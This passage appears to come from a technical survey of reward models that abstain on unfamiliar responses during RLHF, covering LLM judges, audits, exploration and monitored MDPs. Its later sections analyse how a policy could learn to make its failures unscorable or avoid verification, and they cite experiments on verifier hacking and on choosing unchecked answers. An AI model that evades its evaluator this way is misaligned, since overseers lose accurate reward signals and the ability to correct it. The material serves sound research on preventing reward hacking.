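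## Getting a judgement on unfamiliar responses

A developer can treat an abstention as a request for a better label. The reward model scores familiar responses, and a slower, more reliable evaluator judges the rest. The evaluator could be a person or a large language model that reasons at length before giving a verdict. Training can then reinforce a good answer in an unfamiliar style and suppress a bad one. Neutral values, masks, frozen probabilities and penalties don't allow this, because developers apply them without finding out how good the response is.

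### Sending uncertain comparisons to a judge

In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) combined a fast reward model with a slow judge. Their pairwise reward model takes a prompt and two responses and returns the difference in quality. Adding a constant to both responses' scores would not change this difference, so its uncertainty is well defined. They trained the model from Llama-3.1-8B on 6,766 human comparisons, showing it each pair in both orders.

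The model uses an SNGP output layer, whose variance v grows with distance from the training data. It computes u = √(1 + 10v) and divides its raw output by u. If labellers split evenly between two poems, the score difference is near zero, but u stays small if such poems are familiar, so the system doesn't send them to the judge.

Policy training works as follows:

1. Sample four responses to a prompt and run the reward model on all six pairs.
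2. If u is no higher than a threshold, use the model's difference.
3. Otherwise, ask the judge, DeepSeek-R1, whether the first response is better, the second is better or they tie. Convert the verdict to +2, −2 or 0.
4. Set each response's advantage to its average difference from the other three.

The last step is ordinary RLOO, because a score minus the mean of the other scores equals the average of the differences.

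In the group where A, B and C score 1, 2 and 3, the reward model wrongly gives D, the unfamiliar response, a 6. If the system flags the three pairs that include D, and the judge finds D better than A, equal to B and worse than C, the advantages are −1.67 for A, 0 for B, +1.67 for C and 0 for D. With the correct score of 2 for D, they would have been −1.33, 0, +1.33 and 0, so three coarse verdicts nearly undo the error. If the judge had preferred D to all three, D's advantage would have been +2, the largest in the group. One unfamiliar response takes three judge calls in a group of four and 15 in a group of 16.

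Xu and colleagues first tested the system on two benchmarks, without training a policy. RM-Bench, the harder of the two, contains pairs built so that style misleads the reward model. As a control, they sent the same number of randomly chosen pairs to the judge.

| Benchmark | Share sent to the judge | Accuracy, uncertain pairs sent | Accuracy, random pairs sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 0% | 87.3% | 87.3% |
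| RewardBench | 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% |
| RewardBench | 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% |
| RewardBench | 100% | 92.3% | 92.3% |
| RM-Bench | 0% | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| RM-Bench | 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| RM-Bench | 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |
| RM-Bench | 100% | 88.1% | 88.1% |

Choosing pairs by uncertainty clearly beats choosing at random. On RewardBench, sending 42.5% of pairs to the judge captured most of the gain from sending all of them. The uncertain pairs also took the judge longer (609 seconds in total, against 541 for random ones), so counting calls makes the method look slightly more efficient than it is.

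They then trained policies on about 19,500 prompts and tested them on three sets of open-ended questions. Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval measure win rates against a fixed opponent, and AlpacaEval adjusts its rate for response length. MT-Bench grades responses out of 10.

| Policy | Share of pairs judged | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 24.5% | 22.3% | 7.47 |
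| Reward model only | 0% | 28.1% | 25.4% | 7.65 |
| Uncertain pairs judged | 6.6% | 28.9% | 26.3% | 7.65 |
| Uncertain pairs judged | 18.3% | 29.8% | 26.5% | 7.71 |
| Random pairs judged | 6.4% | 26.5% | 25.7% | 7.71 |
| Random pairs judged | 17.5% | 28.5% | 26.0% | 7.45 |

These gains are small. Judging 18.3% of the pairs added 1.7 points on Arena-Hard, where each win rate has a confidence interval of about ±2 points. Judging uncertain pairs worked better than judging random ones in most of the comparisons, which is some evidence that the effect is real.

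The gains were probably modest in part because the policy wrote few unfamiliar responses. At the same threshold of 1.35, the system flagged 24% of the RewardBench pairs and 27% of the RM-Bench pairs, but only 6.6% of the pairs from policy training. The run made one pass through the prompts. A longer run that moved the policy further would probably give the judge more errors to correct.

### Where the judge fails

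On the hard part of RM-Bench, DeepSeek-R1 was right 78.9% of the time, compared with 44.9% for the reward model. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that accuracy justifies a reward difference of only 1.3, whereas a difference of 2 corresponds to 88% confidence. On RewardBench's ordinary chat, DeepSeek-R1 was no better than the reward model (95.5% against 95.8%), but the two together reached 98.3%, so at least there they made different mistakes.

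The reward model and the judge probably share other mistakes. A fluent answer that cites an invented paper can fool any model that has no way to look the paper up. A judge trained on people's preferences may also share the reward model's bias toward long or confident answers. In these cases, sending a pair to the judge produces a second wrong answer with a higher weight. GPT models also graded the policies above, so they would miss a fault that language models generally overlook. A developer can estimate the size of the problem by having people label a sample of the pairs sent to the judge, and can reduce it by giving the judge a search tool or a way to run code.

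Routing by uncertainty also misses the reward model's confident errors. On RewardBench's safety questions, sending a random 42.5% of all pairs to the judge raised accuracy from 89.4% to 91.6%, but sending the most uncertain 42.5% raised it only to 90.0%. A plausible explanation is that the reward model was confident about most safety pairs, including many that it got wrong.

### Retraining on the labels

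In Xu and colleagues' system, each verdict affects one update, and the reward model is not trained on it. If the policy writes the same kind of response a thousand times, the judge has to assess it a thousand times. Xu and colleagues suggest, as an extension, adding the verdicts to the reward model's training data, which would avoid this repetition.

The Bayesian linear head shows which labels reduce uncertainty most. In the earlier example, H = diag(100, 4), so the uncertainty is 0.1 along the first axis and 0.5 along the second. Twenty-one more comparisons would reduce the uncertainty to 0.09 if they were along the first axis, or to 0.2 if they were along the second. The comparisons must pair unfamiliar responses with familiar ones, because a feature that both responses share cancels out.

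*Outlier-Aware Preference Optimization for Large Language Models* (Srivastava, Nalli and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea repeatedly during training. The method uses an energy-based score, meant to separate unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones, to find cases that the reward model may misjudge. It then obtains trusted labels for those cases and updates both the policy and the reward model. The paper reports that the policy improved on MT-Bench and the reward model improved on RewardBench.

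Sun, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty and Influence Aware Reward Model Refinement*, add a second criterion, because some uncertain responses have little bearing on what the policy learns. Their procedure is:

1. Train a policy with PPO on the average score of several reward models, which are low-rank adapters of one network, and save the responses it writes.
2. Keep the half on which the reward models' scores vary most.
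3. Estimate each remaining response's influence by comparing its training gradient with the gradients of good answers from a validation set. Keep the more influential half.
4. Have GPT-4 grade these responses from 1 to 5.
5. Convert each grade to a point in each reward model's own range of scores, so that a 4 becomes its 80th percentile, for example.
6. Fit the reward models to these targets and train the policy again.

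The table gives the policy's average score under a separate 13-billion-parameter reward model. Ordinary retraining also used GPT-4's labels on a quarter of the saved responses, but those responses were chosen at random.

| Reward model size | Task | PPO, no new labels | Ordinary retraining | Uncertain and influential responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | Helpfulness | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
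| 2 billion | Harmlessness | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| 7 billion | Helpfulness | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| 7 billion | Harmlessness | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.88 |

In Sun and colleagues' experiment, the choice of which responses to label mattered more than labelling itself, and dropping either criterion made the results worse. In Gleave and Irving's experiment, by contrast, choosing labels by ensemble disagreement did no better than choosing at random. They chose from a fixed dataset, while Sun and colleagues chose from responses generated by a policy being trained to maximise the reward models' scores. Errors are larger on such responses, and disagreement should be more informative.

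The evidence has two weaknesses. GPT-4 both supplied the labels and judged the head-to-head comparisons between policies, which gave an advantage to policies that had learned GPT-4's preferences. The variance also comes from scores not centred within each prompt, so the models may have agreed on some of the "uncertain" responses. Retraining didn't improve the reward model on reasoning, perhaps because few reasoning problems were selected.

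### Learning by saying "I don't know"

*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) defines a framework from learning theory for a model that can abstain and then get the answer. The model, called the learner, receives one input at a time. It must either predict accurately or answer "I don't know", in which case it sees the correct label, possibly with noise. A successful learner makes no inaccurate predictions, with high probability, and answers "I don't know" only a limited number of times.

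In the simplest case, the learner starts with a finite list of rules, one of which is true. It predicts when all the remaining rules agree and abstains otherwise. The label it receives after each abstention eliminates at least one rule, so a list of 1,000 rules leads to at most 999 abstentions. This is an idealised version of an ensemble that abstains when its members disagree.

A learner that must avoid every mistake may have to abstain many times. Allowing an occasional mistake can greatly reduce that number, which matters when labels are expensive. If the labels are yes or no, a learner that never abstains and always follows the majority of surviving rules makes at most nine mistakes with 1,000 rules, since each mistake eliminates at least half of them. *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* (2010) studies learners that can abstain but may also make a limited number of mistakes.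 Suppose the learner may make one mistake. Until it does, it can follow the majority when at most 31 rules disagree with it, and abstain otherwise. Each of these abstentions eliminates at least 32 rules, and a mistake leaves at most 31. After a mistake, the learner abstains whenever the remaining rules disagree, so it abstains at most 61 times in all.

The guarantee depends on the true rule being among the candidates. Eisenstein and colleagues' reward models all overrated responses formatted as lists, so an ensemble of them would agree, predict confidently and never trigger a request for the label that would correct the error.

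### Optimism

A learner that waits for unfamiliar inputs to arrive may never see the useful ones. In reinforcement learning, the agent's own choices decide what it sees, which is the setting Li and colleagues had in mind. R-max, an algorithm from the early 2000s, makes the agent seek out what it doesn't know:

1. Mark each action in each state as unknown until the agent has tried it m times.
2. Pretend that an unknown action leads to the highest possible reward at every later step.
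3. Choose the best plan under this assumption and follow it.
4. When an action reaches m trials, replace the assumption with the recorded results.

If the plan avoids unknown actions, it is nearly optimal, because it beats even the most optimistic estimate of what they could achieve. If it includes an unknown action, the agent soon tries it and learns from the result. MOReL makes a pessimistic assumption about unknown actions instead, because an offline agent can't try them.

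R-max needs a count for every action in every state, which is impractical for text because almost every response is new. Online preference training uses a looser version of R-max. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) describes the usual loop: fit a reward model to the comparisons, train the policy on its scores, sample new pairs of responses from the policy, and have them labelled for the next round. In this loop, only the policy's randomness produces anything new.

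According to *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025), several recent methods instead choose the reward function r that maximises

(fit to the comparisons) + α · (best objective a policy can achieve under r).

This raises uncertain scores because doing so reduces the fit only slightly. Suppose response A is known to score 0.3, and a few comparisons put B at 0 with a standard error of 1. Moving B to 1 reduces the fit by 1²/2 = 0.5. With α = 1 and a policy that always picks the higher score, the total is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, compared with 0.3 if B stays at 0. So the method raises B and the policy tries it. If more comparisons had cut the standard error to 0.1, moving B to 1 would reduce the fit by 50, and the policy would choose A.

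Two methods apply this to direct preference optimization, which has no separate reward model. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (2024) makes a one-line change to the training objective. It proves that, under certain conditions on exploration, the policy gets close to the best one with a reasonable number of labels, even if the starting model rarely writes good responses. *Self-Exploring Language Models* (2024) adds a term that lowers the log-probability of the policy's own samples, with weight π_ref/π. Averaged over those samples, this makes the reference policy's typical responses less likely. The term pushes the policy away from its starting point wherever the comparisons contain no information to hold it in place.

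A developer can also add a bonus for novelty directly to the score. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) computes this bonus from the language model's hidden states, using the same kind of formula as the linear head's uncertainty. A pessimistic method subtracts nearly the same quantity. With λ = 1 and one earlier response at (1, 0), a second response at (1, 0) gets a bonus of √(1/2) ≈ 0.71, while one at (0, 1) gets 1.

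### Collecting responses without rewarding them

Giving an unscored response an optimistic score makes sense only if someone later labels it. In the earlier three-response example, if the highest possible score is 1, an optimistic method gives the unscored response a 1, and training raises its probability from 20% to 30.6%. Suppose that response is gibberish with a quality of −1. If the policy is released before the response is labelled, its average quality is 0.31. Once a labeller scores the response −1, training cuts its probability to 0.8% and raises the policy's average quality to 0.87.

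Developers should therefore separate the responses they collect for labelling from the responses they reward when training the policy that people will use. The simplest way is to sample extra responses from the current policy, send the most unfamiliar ones to labellers, and update the policy only on the resulting labels. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* uses its novelty measure at inference time as well as in training, so a developer could use that measure to select a varied batch without changing the policy's probabilities.

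Selection can't find a response that the policy almost never writes. To find such responses, a developer can train a second copy of the policy with an exploration bonus, use it only to collect responses, and then discard it. With β = 0.5, a bonus of 5 points multiplies a response's odds by about 22,000 relative to familiar responses with the same score. A new kind of proof that the reference policy writes once in a million attempts would rise to about 2% of the copy's responses if it were the only unfamiliar response the copy could write. But if gibberish and other junk make up 0.1% of the reference policy's responses and get the same bonus, they would make up about 96% of the copy's responses, and the proof would appear only about once in a thousand. Labellers would need a quick way to discard the junk, such as an automated judge that flags incoherent text.

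### Errors that leave no trace

Requesting labels only on abstentions assumes that the evaluator's other scores are sound. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove that the training record alone can't confirm this. They study training against an automatic checker that accepts or rejects each response. The checker accepts every correct response but also some incorrect ones, such as code that passes the available tests and fails on other inputs. The record may contain every prompt, response, verdict, probability and gradient from training. The proof goes as follows:

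1. Take any account of which accepted responses are really correct, under which the policy writes both correct responses and accepted errors.
2. Construct a second account by swapping the two groups, so that every accepted response that was correct is now an error, and vice versa.
3. Imagine training under each account with the same random choices. The checker gives the same verdicts, so the updates, the later responses and the whole record are identical.
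4. Any monitor that reads only the record therefore reaches the same conclusion about an accepted response in both cases, and is wrong in one of them.

Randomising the monitor doesn't help, since its error rates under the two accounts still add up to 100%. Because of the same swap, the record alone isn't enough to correct the training. If an update makes accepted errors rarer under one account without making correct responses rarer, it makes correct responses rarer under the other account. This applies to KL penalties too, which limit how far the policy moves but don't identify which accepted responses it should abandon.

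The theorem rules out a guarantee of success, but a monitor can still succeed in some cases. One that can do arithmetic may well notice a wrong sum, because it has knowledge that the checker lacks. The human comparisons used to train a reward model also contain outside information, but only about differences that people examined. If nobody checked citations, the data are the same whether or not people would reject invented ones, and so are the reward model's scores, uncertainty and abstentions.

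Accepted errors can become more common even when the checker rewards them no more than correct answers. Suppose a prompt has one correct response, one accepted error and one rejected response. An ordinary gradient step moves common responses more than rare ones, so the accepted response that starts out more common becomes even more common relative to the other. In simulations with many responses, Moya and colleagues varied the initial share of errors among accepted responses. When that share was 10%, the total share of correct responses rose throughout. At 30%, it rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell from the start. The checker's average reward rose in all three cases.

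### Correcting the policy with audits

Their remedy is to audit some accepted responses, meaning that a trusted source says whether each is correct. Let g be the gradient of the probability that the checker accepts a response, and h the gradient of the probability of an accepted error, estimated from the audits. Subtracting a multiple of h from the update makes errors rarer, but it can also suppress correct responses that share parameters with them. So they first remove the part of h that points along g:

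v = h − (gᵀh/‖g‖²) · g, update = g − λv.

Because v is perpendicular to g, the correction doesn't change the growth in acceptance at that moment. Each accepted response is either correct or an error, so any reduction in the growth of accepted errors is matched by an equal increase in the growth of accepted correct responses. For example, let g = (1, 0), h = (0.5, 0.2) and λ = 20.

| Update | Growth of correct responses | Growth of accepted errors | Growth of acceptance |
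|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only, g | +0.5 | +0.5 | +1.0 |
| Without projection, g − λh | −3.7 | −5.3 | −9.0 |
| With projection, g − λv | +1.3 | −0.3 | +1.0 |

Errors decline only if the correction is strong enough to outweigh the reward, which here requires λ to exceed 12.5. The theorem assumes that the audits cover every error the policy writes, but an auditor can estimate h without bias from a random sample by checking each accepted response with a known probability ρ and counting each error found 1/ρ times.

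Moya and colleagues tested this on a 500-million-parameter Qwen2 model. The task was to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits using a given lookup table, and the checker checked only the last pair. Each prompt included a hint with the right last pair and a wrong beginning, so copying the hint passed the check. They first fine-tuned the model on a mixture of correct solutions, copied hints and rejected answers, then ran 20 rounds of GRPO. The results in the table are for test prompts, averaged over five runs for the trained policies.

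| Training | Accepted responses audited | Correct | Accepted errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before GRPO | – | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| GRPO | None | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| Audits, without projection | All | 98.4% | 1.2% |
| Audits, with projection | All | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| Audits, without projection | A quarter | 96.1% | 3.4% |
| Audits, with projection | A quarter | 95.2% | 4.4% |

Auditing a quarter of the accepted responses took 72 labels per run on average, compared with 293 for auditing all of them. The projection helped early on. With full auditing, 85% of responses were correct after five rounds when the projection was used, compared with 66% when it wasn't. By the end, the projection made no clear difference, so most of the benefit came from the labels.

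Audits could easily find errors in this experiment because more than half of the accepted responses were errors at the start. If only one accepted response in a thousand were an error, 72 random audits would have a 7% chance of finding at least one.

### Splitting a label budget

Some labels must therefore go to responses that the evaluator scored confidently, and at least some of those labels should come from people rather than a language-model judge.

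A simple way to divide the budget is to fix the random checks first:

1. Choose the smallest rate of serious scoring errors worth catching, f, and reserve 3/f labels for randomly chosen scored responses. This gives about a 95% chance of finding at least one error if the true rate is f.
2. Spend the remaining labels on unscored responses.
3. Record each response's chance of selection, and weight its label by the inverse when estimating error rates.
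4. Repeat with fresh responses as the policy changes.

Suppose a round of training produces 10,000 responses, the evaluator scores 8,000 of them, and the developer can afford 500 labels. With f = 1%, 300 labels go to scored responses and 200 to unscored ones. The labellers find that six of the 300 scores were badly wrong and that 80 of the 200 withheld scores would have been. Each labelled response represents 26.7 responses if it was scored and 10 if it was not, so the estimated errors are 160 among scored responses and 800 among unscored ones, together 9.6% of all responses. Dividing 86 errors by 500 labels would give 17%, which is too high because unscored responses are overrepresented in the sample. The separate error rates, 2% for scored responses and 40% for unscored ones, also show that the evaluator abstains where its scores are more likely to be wrong.

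If the checks reveal a cluster of similar errors, the developer should label more responses of that kind and retrain the reward model on them. If they reveal none, the developer should still keep the reserve, because the next update may introduce a new exploit. Rare errors take longer to find. If an error affects one scored response in a thousand, 300 checks have a 26% chance of catching it, and ten rounds of 300 have a 95% chance. Errors do the most damage where training reinforces them, so the developer can check responses with large positive advantages more often, for example at three times the usual rate, as long as every scored response keeps a known chance of selection.

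## When the policy can influence whether it is scored

An evaluator's abstentions depend on what the policy writes. If an unscored response earns more than a bad scored one, training will reinforce whatever makes bad responses unscorable, such as odd notation, mixed languages or great length. Once the policy writes a few unscorable failures by chance, each update makes them more likely relative to scored failures, even if the policy has no intention of hiding failures.

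### What an unscorable failure gains

Suppose a policy has a 40% chance of writing a good response (score 1), a 40% chance of a plain failure (score 0) and a 20% chance of an unscored response in an odd notation. With β = 0.5, the neutral value is 0.717, as in the earlier three-response example. A failure therefore receives 0.717 instead of 0 if the policy writes it in the odd notation.

The neutral value holds the unscored share at 20% only if training can freely shift probability toward good responses. On a hard prompt, the policy may be unable to write more of them. The last two rows of the table show this case, where the policy can't raise its success rate and can only change how often it uses the odd notation.

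| What the policy can do | Unscored share when the value is 0.717 | Value that holds the share at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Write more good responses | 20.0% | 0.717 |
| Use the notation, without knowing which attempts will fail | 27.8% | 0.5 |
| Use the notation only for failures | 40.6% | 0 |

In the last row, the average reward rises from 0.54 to 0.69 while the share of good responses stays at 40%, so the rise in the training curve doesn't reflect better responses.

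If unscored responses are given a value of 0, the worst score, their share doesn't grow in any of these cases. But this also penalizes good responses that happen to be unfamiliar. An original proof that deserves a 1 should gain probability, but its share falls from 20% to 5.6%. A reward model trained on comparisons has no worst score, and the lowest score in the group is an imperfect substitute. If the scored responses get 2, 3 and 4, an unscored response gets a 2, which is three points too high if it would have scored −1.

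### Can one value be neutral and resist evasion?

The conflict can be put as a short argument:

1. The neutral value is an average of a prompt's scores, weighted toward the high ones, so it lies above the worst score unless all the scores are equal.
2. Any response that would score below the value gains by becoming unscored.
3. So a value that leaves unfamiliar responses alone rewards some evasion, and a value that never rewards evasion suppresses good unfamiliar responses.

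The argument is valid, but its importance depends on how easily the policy can produce unscorable text. Suppose good responses and plain failures are about equally common, and the reference policy writes an unscorable failure once in a million attempts. If the policy can't write more good responses, the neutral value raises that rate to about four in a million when β = 0.5, which is harmless. When β = 0.1, it raises the rate to about 1%, and without a KL penalty nothing limits the increase.

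The argument also covers only a value that the developer assigns without looking at the response. Random audits escape it. Suppose people label each unscored response with probability ρ. An unaudited response gets the value c, and an audited one with true quality q gets

c + (q − c)/ρ.

Its average score is then exactly q, whatever c is. With ρ = 10% and c = 0.717, an audited failure gets −6.45 and an audited success gets 3.55, so failures average 0 and successes average 1 when unaudited cases are included. On average, the policy gains nothing by evading the scorer, and a good original proof gets full credit.

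The method makes the scores noisier. A failure's score has a standard deviation of 2.15, more than twice the gap between success and failure. The method suits RLOO, whose advantages are linear in the scores, but GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which would distort the averages. The method also needs labellers who can judge the response.

### A controlled test of the incentive

*Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) reports the closest controlled test. In one task, a small language model judged whether a program was correct. If it answered "buggy", it also had to give an input on which the program fails. It earned a reward of r if a checker confirmed the failure and nothing otherwise. If it answered "correct", nothing checked the answer, so it always earned b, even when the program was buggy.

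Let p be the share of counterexamples that work before training, so that the average reward for an attempt is pr. Across seven conditions, which also included logic problems and school mathematics, no run with pr above b ended with the model mostly avoiding the check. When pr was below b, runs settled on the unchecked answer unless training raised the success rate quickly enough. With pr at 95% of b on one logic task, the rate of attempts fell and then recovered in all four runs. Four control runs, which rewarded attempts at random with the same initial average, all settled on the unchecked answer.

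This threshold matches the middle row of the table, where the policy compares the fixed value with the average score of an attempt. A value somewhat above the worst score can therefore be safe if the policy can't predict which attempts will fail. The neutral value isn't safe even then, because it always exceeds the average when scores differ.

Tilting the rewards too far the other way, with pr at three times b, made both code models call about half of the correct programs buggy. Bottman and Oblomkov suggest starting with a high reward for checked successes and lowering it once the success rate has risen. On a harder logic task with pr at 92% of b, this schedule kept the model at least 67% honest in three runs, while models trained at that ratio from the start were at most 47% honest after 160 steps.

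*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) gives some support for erring on the low side when assigning a value to unscored responses. The researchers trained a model to explain access-control decisions, using a program that could list the true reasons for each one. One flawed verifier did not penalize irrelevant reasons, and a policy trained against it learned to cite eight features in cases where three settled the decision. The verifier's score reached 0.940, while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Verifiers that scored too high did 2.3 times as much damage per unit of ranking error as those that scored too low. The direction of this difference was replicated, but its size is very uncertain. The verifiers gave wrong scores instead of abstaining, so the result applies to abstention only insofar as a generous value for unscored responses acts like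 a generous verifier.

### Rewards that exist but go unseen

A monitored Markov decision process (Mon-MDP) describes this situation formally. An environment produces a reward at every step, and a monitor determines whether the agent observes the true reward or the symbol ⊥, meaning "no reward observed". The agent's actions can affect the monitor as well as the environment. Its goal is to maximise the total of all rewards, including the hidden ones, so the task stays the same if a supervisor leaves the room. In language-model training, the response is the action, its true quality is the reward, and the evaluator is the monitor. The theory requires that the monitor never show a false reward, and no reward model meets that requirement.

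R-max and exploration bonuses fail when rewards are hidden, because they rely on the agent seeing a disappointing reward and lowering its estimate. *Beyond Optimism: Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) shows this with the earlier example of a costly button that reveals rewards. In a corridor with a small coin nearby and a large one at the far end, an optimistic agent skips the button and takes the nearer coin. It sees ⊥ instead of the reward, so its high estimate never changes and it takes the small coin forever.

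A Mon-MDP is solvable, meaning the agent can learn the best policy, if the agent can at least sometimes observe each reward. If even one reward is never observable, the problem is unsolvable, because the agent can't distinguish a world where that reward is high from one where it is low. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* then aims for the minimax-optimal policy, which is the best policy if every never-observable reward takes its lowest possible value. In the paper's illustration, one path leads to gold bars, another to a snake, and a third to either a snake or a more valuable treasure that the agent can never see. The minimax-optimal policy takes the gold, even if the third path leads to treasure.

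Assuming the worst from the start would stop the agent from finding out which rewards it could observe. The algorithm therefore separates the two tasks:

1. If the agent has observed an action's reward, use the average plus a bonus that shrinks with more observations.
2. If it never has, assume the lowest possible reward.
3. In some episodes, ignore the rewards and try to observe new ones. The incentive to try an action is mainly 1 − exp(−k/n), where n is the number of attempts that showed nothing and k is a constant. This is an upper estimate of the chance of seeing the reward.
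4. Make these episodes rarer over time.

With k = 5, the estimated chance is 39% after ten failed attempts and 5% after a hundred, so the agent gradually gives up on rewards it can't observe. The paper proves that the number of steps with poor decisions has an upper limit that grows as 1/ρ, where ρ is now the lowest probability of seeing an observable reward. An agent that sees rewards 5% of the time may need 20 times as long as one that always sees them.

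The algorithm beat the method of Parisi and colleagues on 43 of 48 small benchmarks and matched it on the other five. In a separate test, some squares of a grid had rewards that the agent could never observe, and the algorithm learned to avoid them. But every hidden reward was −10, the lowest in the task, so the pessimistic assumption was exactly right. The test therefore didn't measure how much reward the algorithm would miss by avoiding squares with high hidden rewards. Like R-max, the algorithm relies on counts, which are impractical for text.

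The order of its steps is still useful for training a language model. The developer should first get labels for the kinds of unscored response that people can judge, and assign the worst score only to the kinds that nobody can judge. Fewer responses are then penalized merely for being unfamiliar, and the policy is no longer rewarded for evading the scorer in cases where audits can't prevent it.

### Generalising to unmonitored areas

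Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2025), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, used neural networks to handle a problem with more than 10¹⁸ states. A simulated robot gets a point for watering a dry plant and loses one for overwatering. In the first experiment, it could pay 0.2 points at any step to see its reward. They compared three treatments of ⊥:

| Treatment of ⊥ | When the trained robot asked for monitoring |
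|---|---|
| Replace with zero | Always |
| Ignore those steps | Only when watering |
| Fill in with a learned reward model | Almost never |

Only the third treatment led to the best policy, which waters plants without paying to see the result. When unseen rewards count as zero, watering a dry plant appears to earn nothing unless the robot pays for monitoring, so the robot pays every time. The same rule should make an agent avoid monitoring when its rewards are mostly negative, since zero is then an improvement. The experiment didn't test this, but it shows that how unseen rewards are treated can determine whether an agent seeks monitoring.

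In a second experiment, the robot saw rewards only in the left half of a room. A reward model trained on those rewards led it to water plants correctly in the right half too, although the problem is formally unsolvable. When the researchers placed cacti only in the right half, the robot watered them about as often as ordinary plants, losing a point each time. The reward model had extended its scores to an unfamiliar plant, the error that abstention should prevent.

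To make the robot cautious, Mohammedalamen and Bowling trained 500 reward models and optimised the policy for the worst five, or the single worst, of ten sampled models. The robot then watered the most frequently watered type of novel plant only about a fifth as often, and watered familiar plants somewhat more. The same caution would have harmed a novel plant that needed water.

### An analogy: rewarding "I don't know"

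Many developers reward a policy for admitting that it doesn't know an answer. The experiments below are only an analogy for evaluator abstention, because in them the policy itself declines to answer. Both settings include an option that earns a fixed reward instead of a grade.

Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns −1, and "I don't know" earns a. Under Chow's rule, a rational policy should answer when its probability of being right exceeds (1 + a)/2. *TIAR* (2026) points out that this threshold is 50% when a = 0.

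Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, trained separate policies with different values of a. At a = −1, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model answered nearly every question. At a = −0.9, the share it answered dropped abruptly, although the threshold was only 5%. Increasing a beyond −0.9 changed that share little, as the table shows for three sets of factual questions.

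| Reward for "I don't know" | Rational threshold | Natural Questions answered | PopQA answered | TriviaQA answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 51.7% | 19.5% | 73.9% |
| 0 | 50% | 50.6% | 19.7% | 72.7% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 47.0% | 23.2% | 72.7% |

Part of the abrupt drop may be rational, since a model often either knows an obscure fact or has almost no chance of guessing it. In other experiments, the reward gave more control. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that adjusting the reward directly controls the trade-off between accuracy and false answers. In *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025), penalising errors on logic puzzles cut wrong answers from 48.4% to 7.8%. But refusals rose from zero to 70.3%, so at most 21.9% of responses were correct, compared with up to 51.6% before.

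Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor*, explain how such training can go much too far. Let s = σ(v) be the probability that the policy answers, v₀ the starting value of v, and m the average score from answering, with refusals worth zero. The two forces on v are

reward: s(1 − s) · m, and KL penalty: β · s(1 − s) · (v₀ − v).

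If answering loses points on average over the training questions, the reward pushes v down. Because questions share parameters, v also falls on questions that the model can answer. As s approaches zero, both the reward's push and the KL penalty's pull back toward the starting policy vanish. For a policy that starts by answering 88% of questions (v₀ = 2), the KL penalty's pull is about 60 times weaker at v = −7 than at v = 0, even though v is much further from v₀.

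The researchers tested this on a 1.5-billion-parameter model and a mixture of easy and hard questions. In all three runs, the median probability of answering on 500 easy questions fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten updates. When they forced the model to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time. Removing the reward signal from the hard questions prevented the collapse. A single 7-billion-parameter run also collapsed within ten updates, but it recovered after more than 6,000 updates.

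GRPO adds another distortion by dividing by the group's standard deviation. If a group of eight has seven refusals scored zero and one wrong answer, the size of the penalty cancels, and the wrong answer's advantage is −√7 ≈ −2.65 whether the penalty is 0.1 or 9.

### What carries over to an abstaining evaluator

The formulas for the two forces apply to any choice between two kinds of response, so s can also be the probability of writing something that the evaluator can score. If every unscored response gets the same fixed value, and that value exceeds the average score on hard prompts, an unscorable style learned on those prompts could spread to easy ones. The KL penalty would then do little to reverse it. GRPO's distortion also occurs here. If seven unscored responses each get 0.717, a single scored response gets an advantage of −2.65 whether its score is 0.7 or −5.

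Computing the neutral value separately for each prompt reduces the danger. If every scored response to a hard prompt gets a zero, the neutral value is also zero, and the policy gains nothing by evading scoring. *TIAR* instead raises the reward for refusals to 1 when every attempted answer fails. This makes sense for "I don't know", which is the right response to a question beyond the model's ability. Applying the same rule to unscored responses would give evasion its highest reward on the prompts where the policy does worst.

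Evasion would probably develop more slowly than the analogy suggests, because "I don't know" is a short phrase that the reference policy already uses, while text that makes a reward model abstain may be rare and hard to find. But evasion may be harder for users to notice than a refusal, since an unscored failure can look like an ordinary answer.

Che and colleagues prevent the collapse by making the model answer every question and report its confidence separately. Users are then shown only the answers whose confidence passes a threshold. In their 1.5-billion-parameter runs, this raised the share of questions answered from 47% to about 80%. The method doesn't help when an evaluator can't judge a response, because the response still has no grade.

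### Signs of evasion in real training

No published experiment appears to show a policy learning to make a reward model abstain on unfamiliar text. The closest evidence comes from masking responses that exceed a length cap. In the earlier experiment from *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, masking these responses and computing the baseline from only the scored ones made truncation more common.

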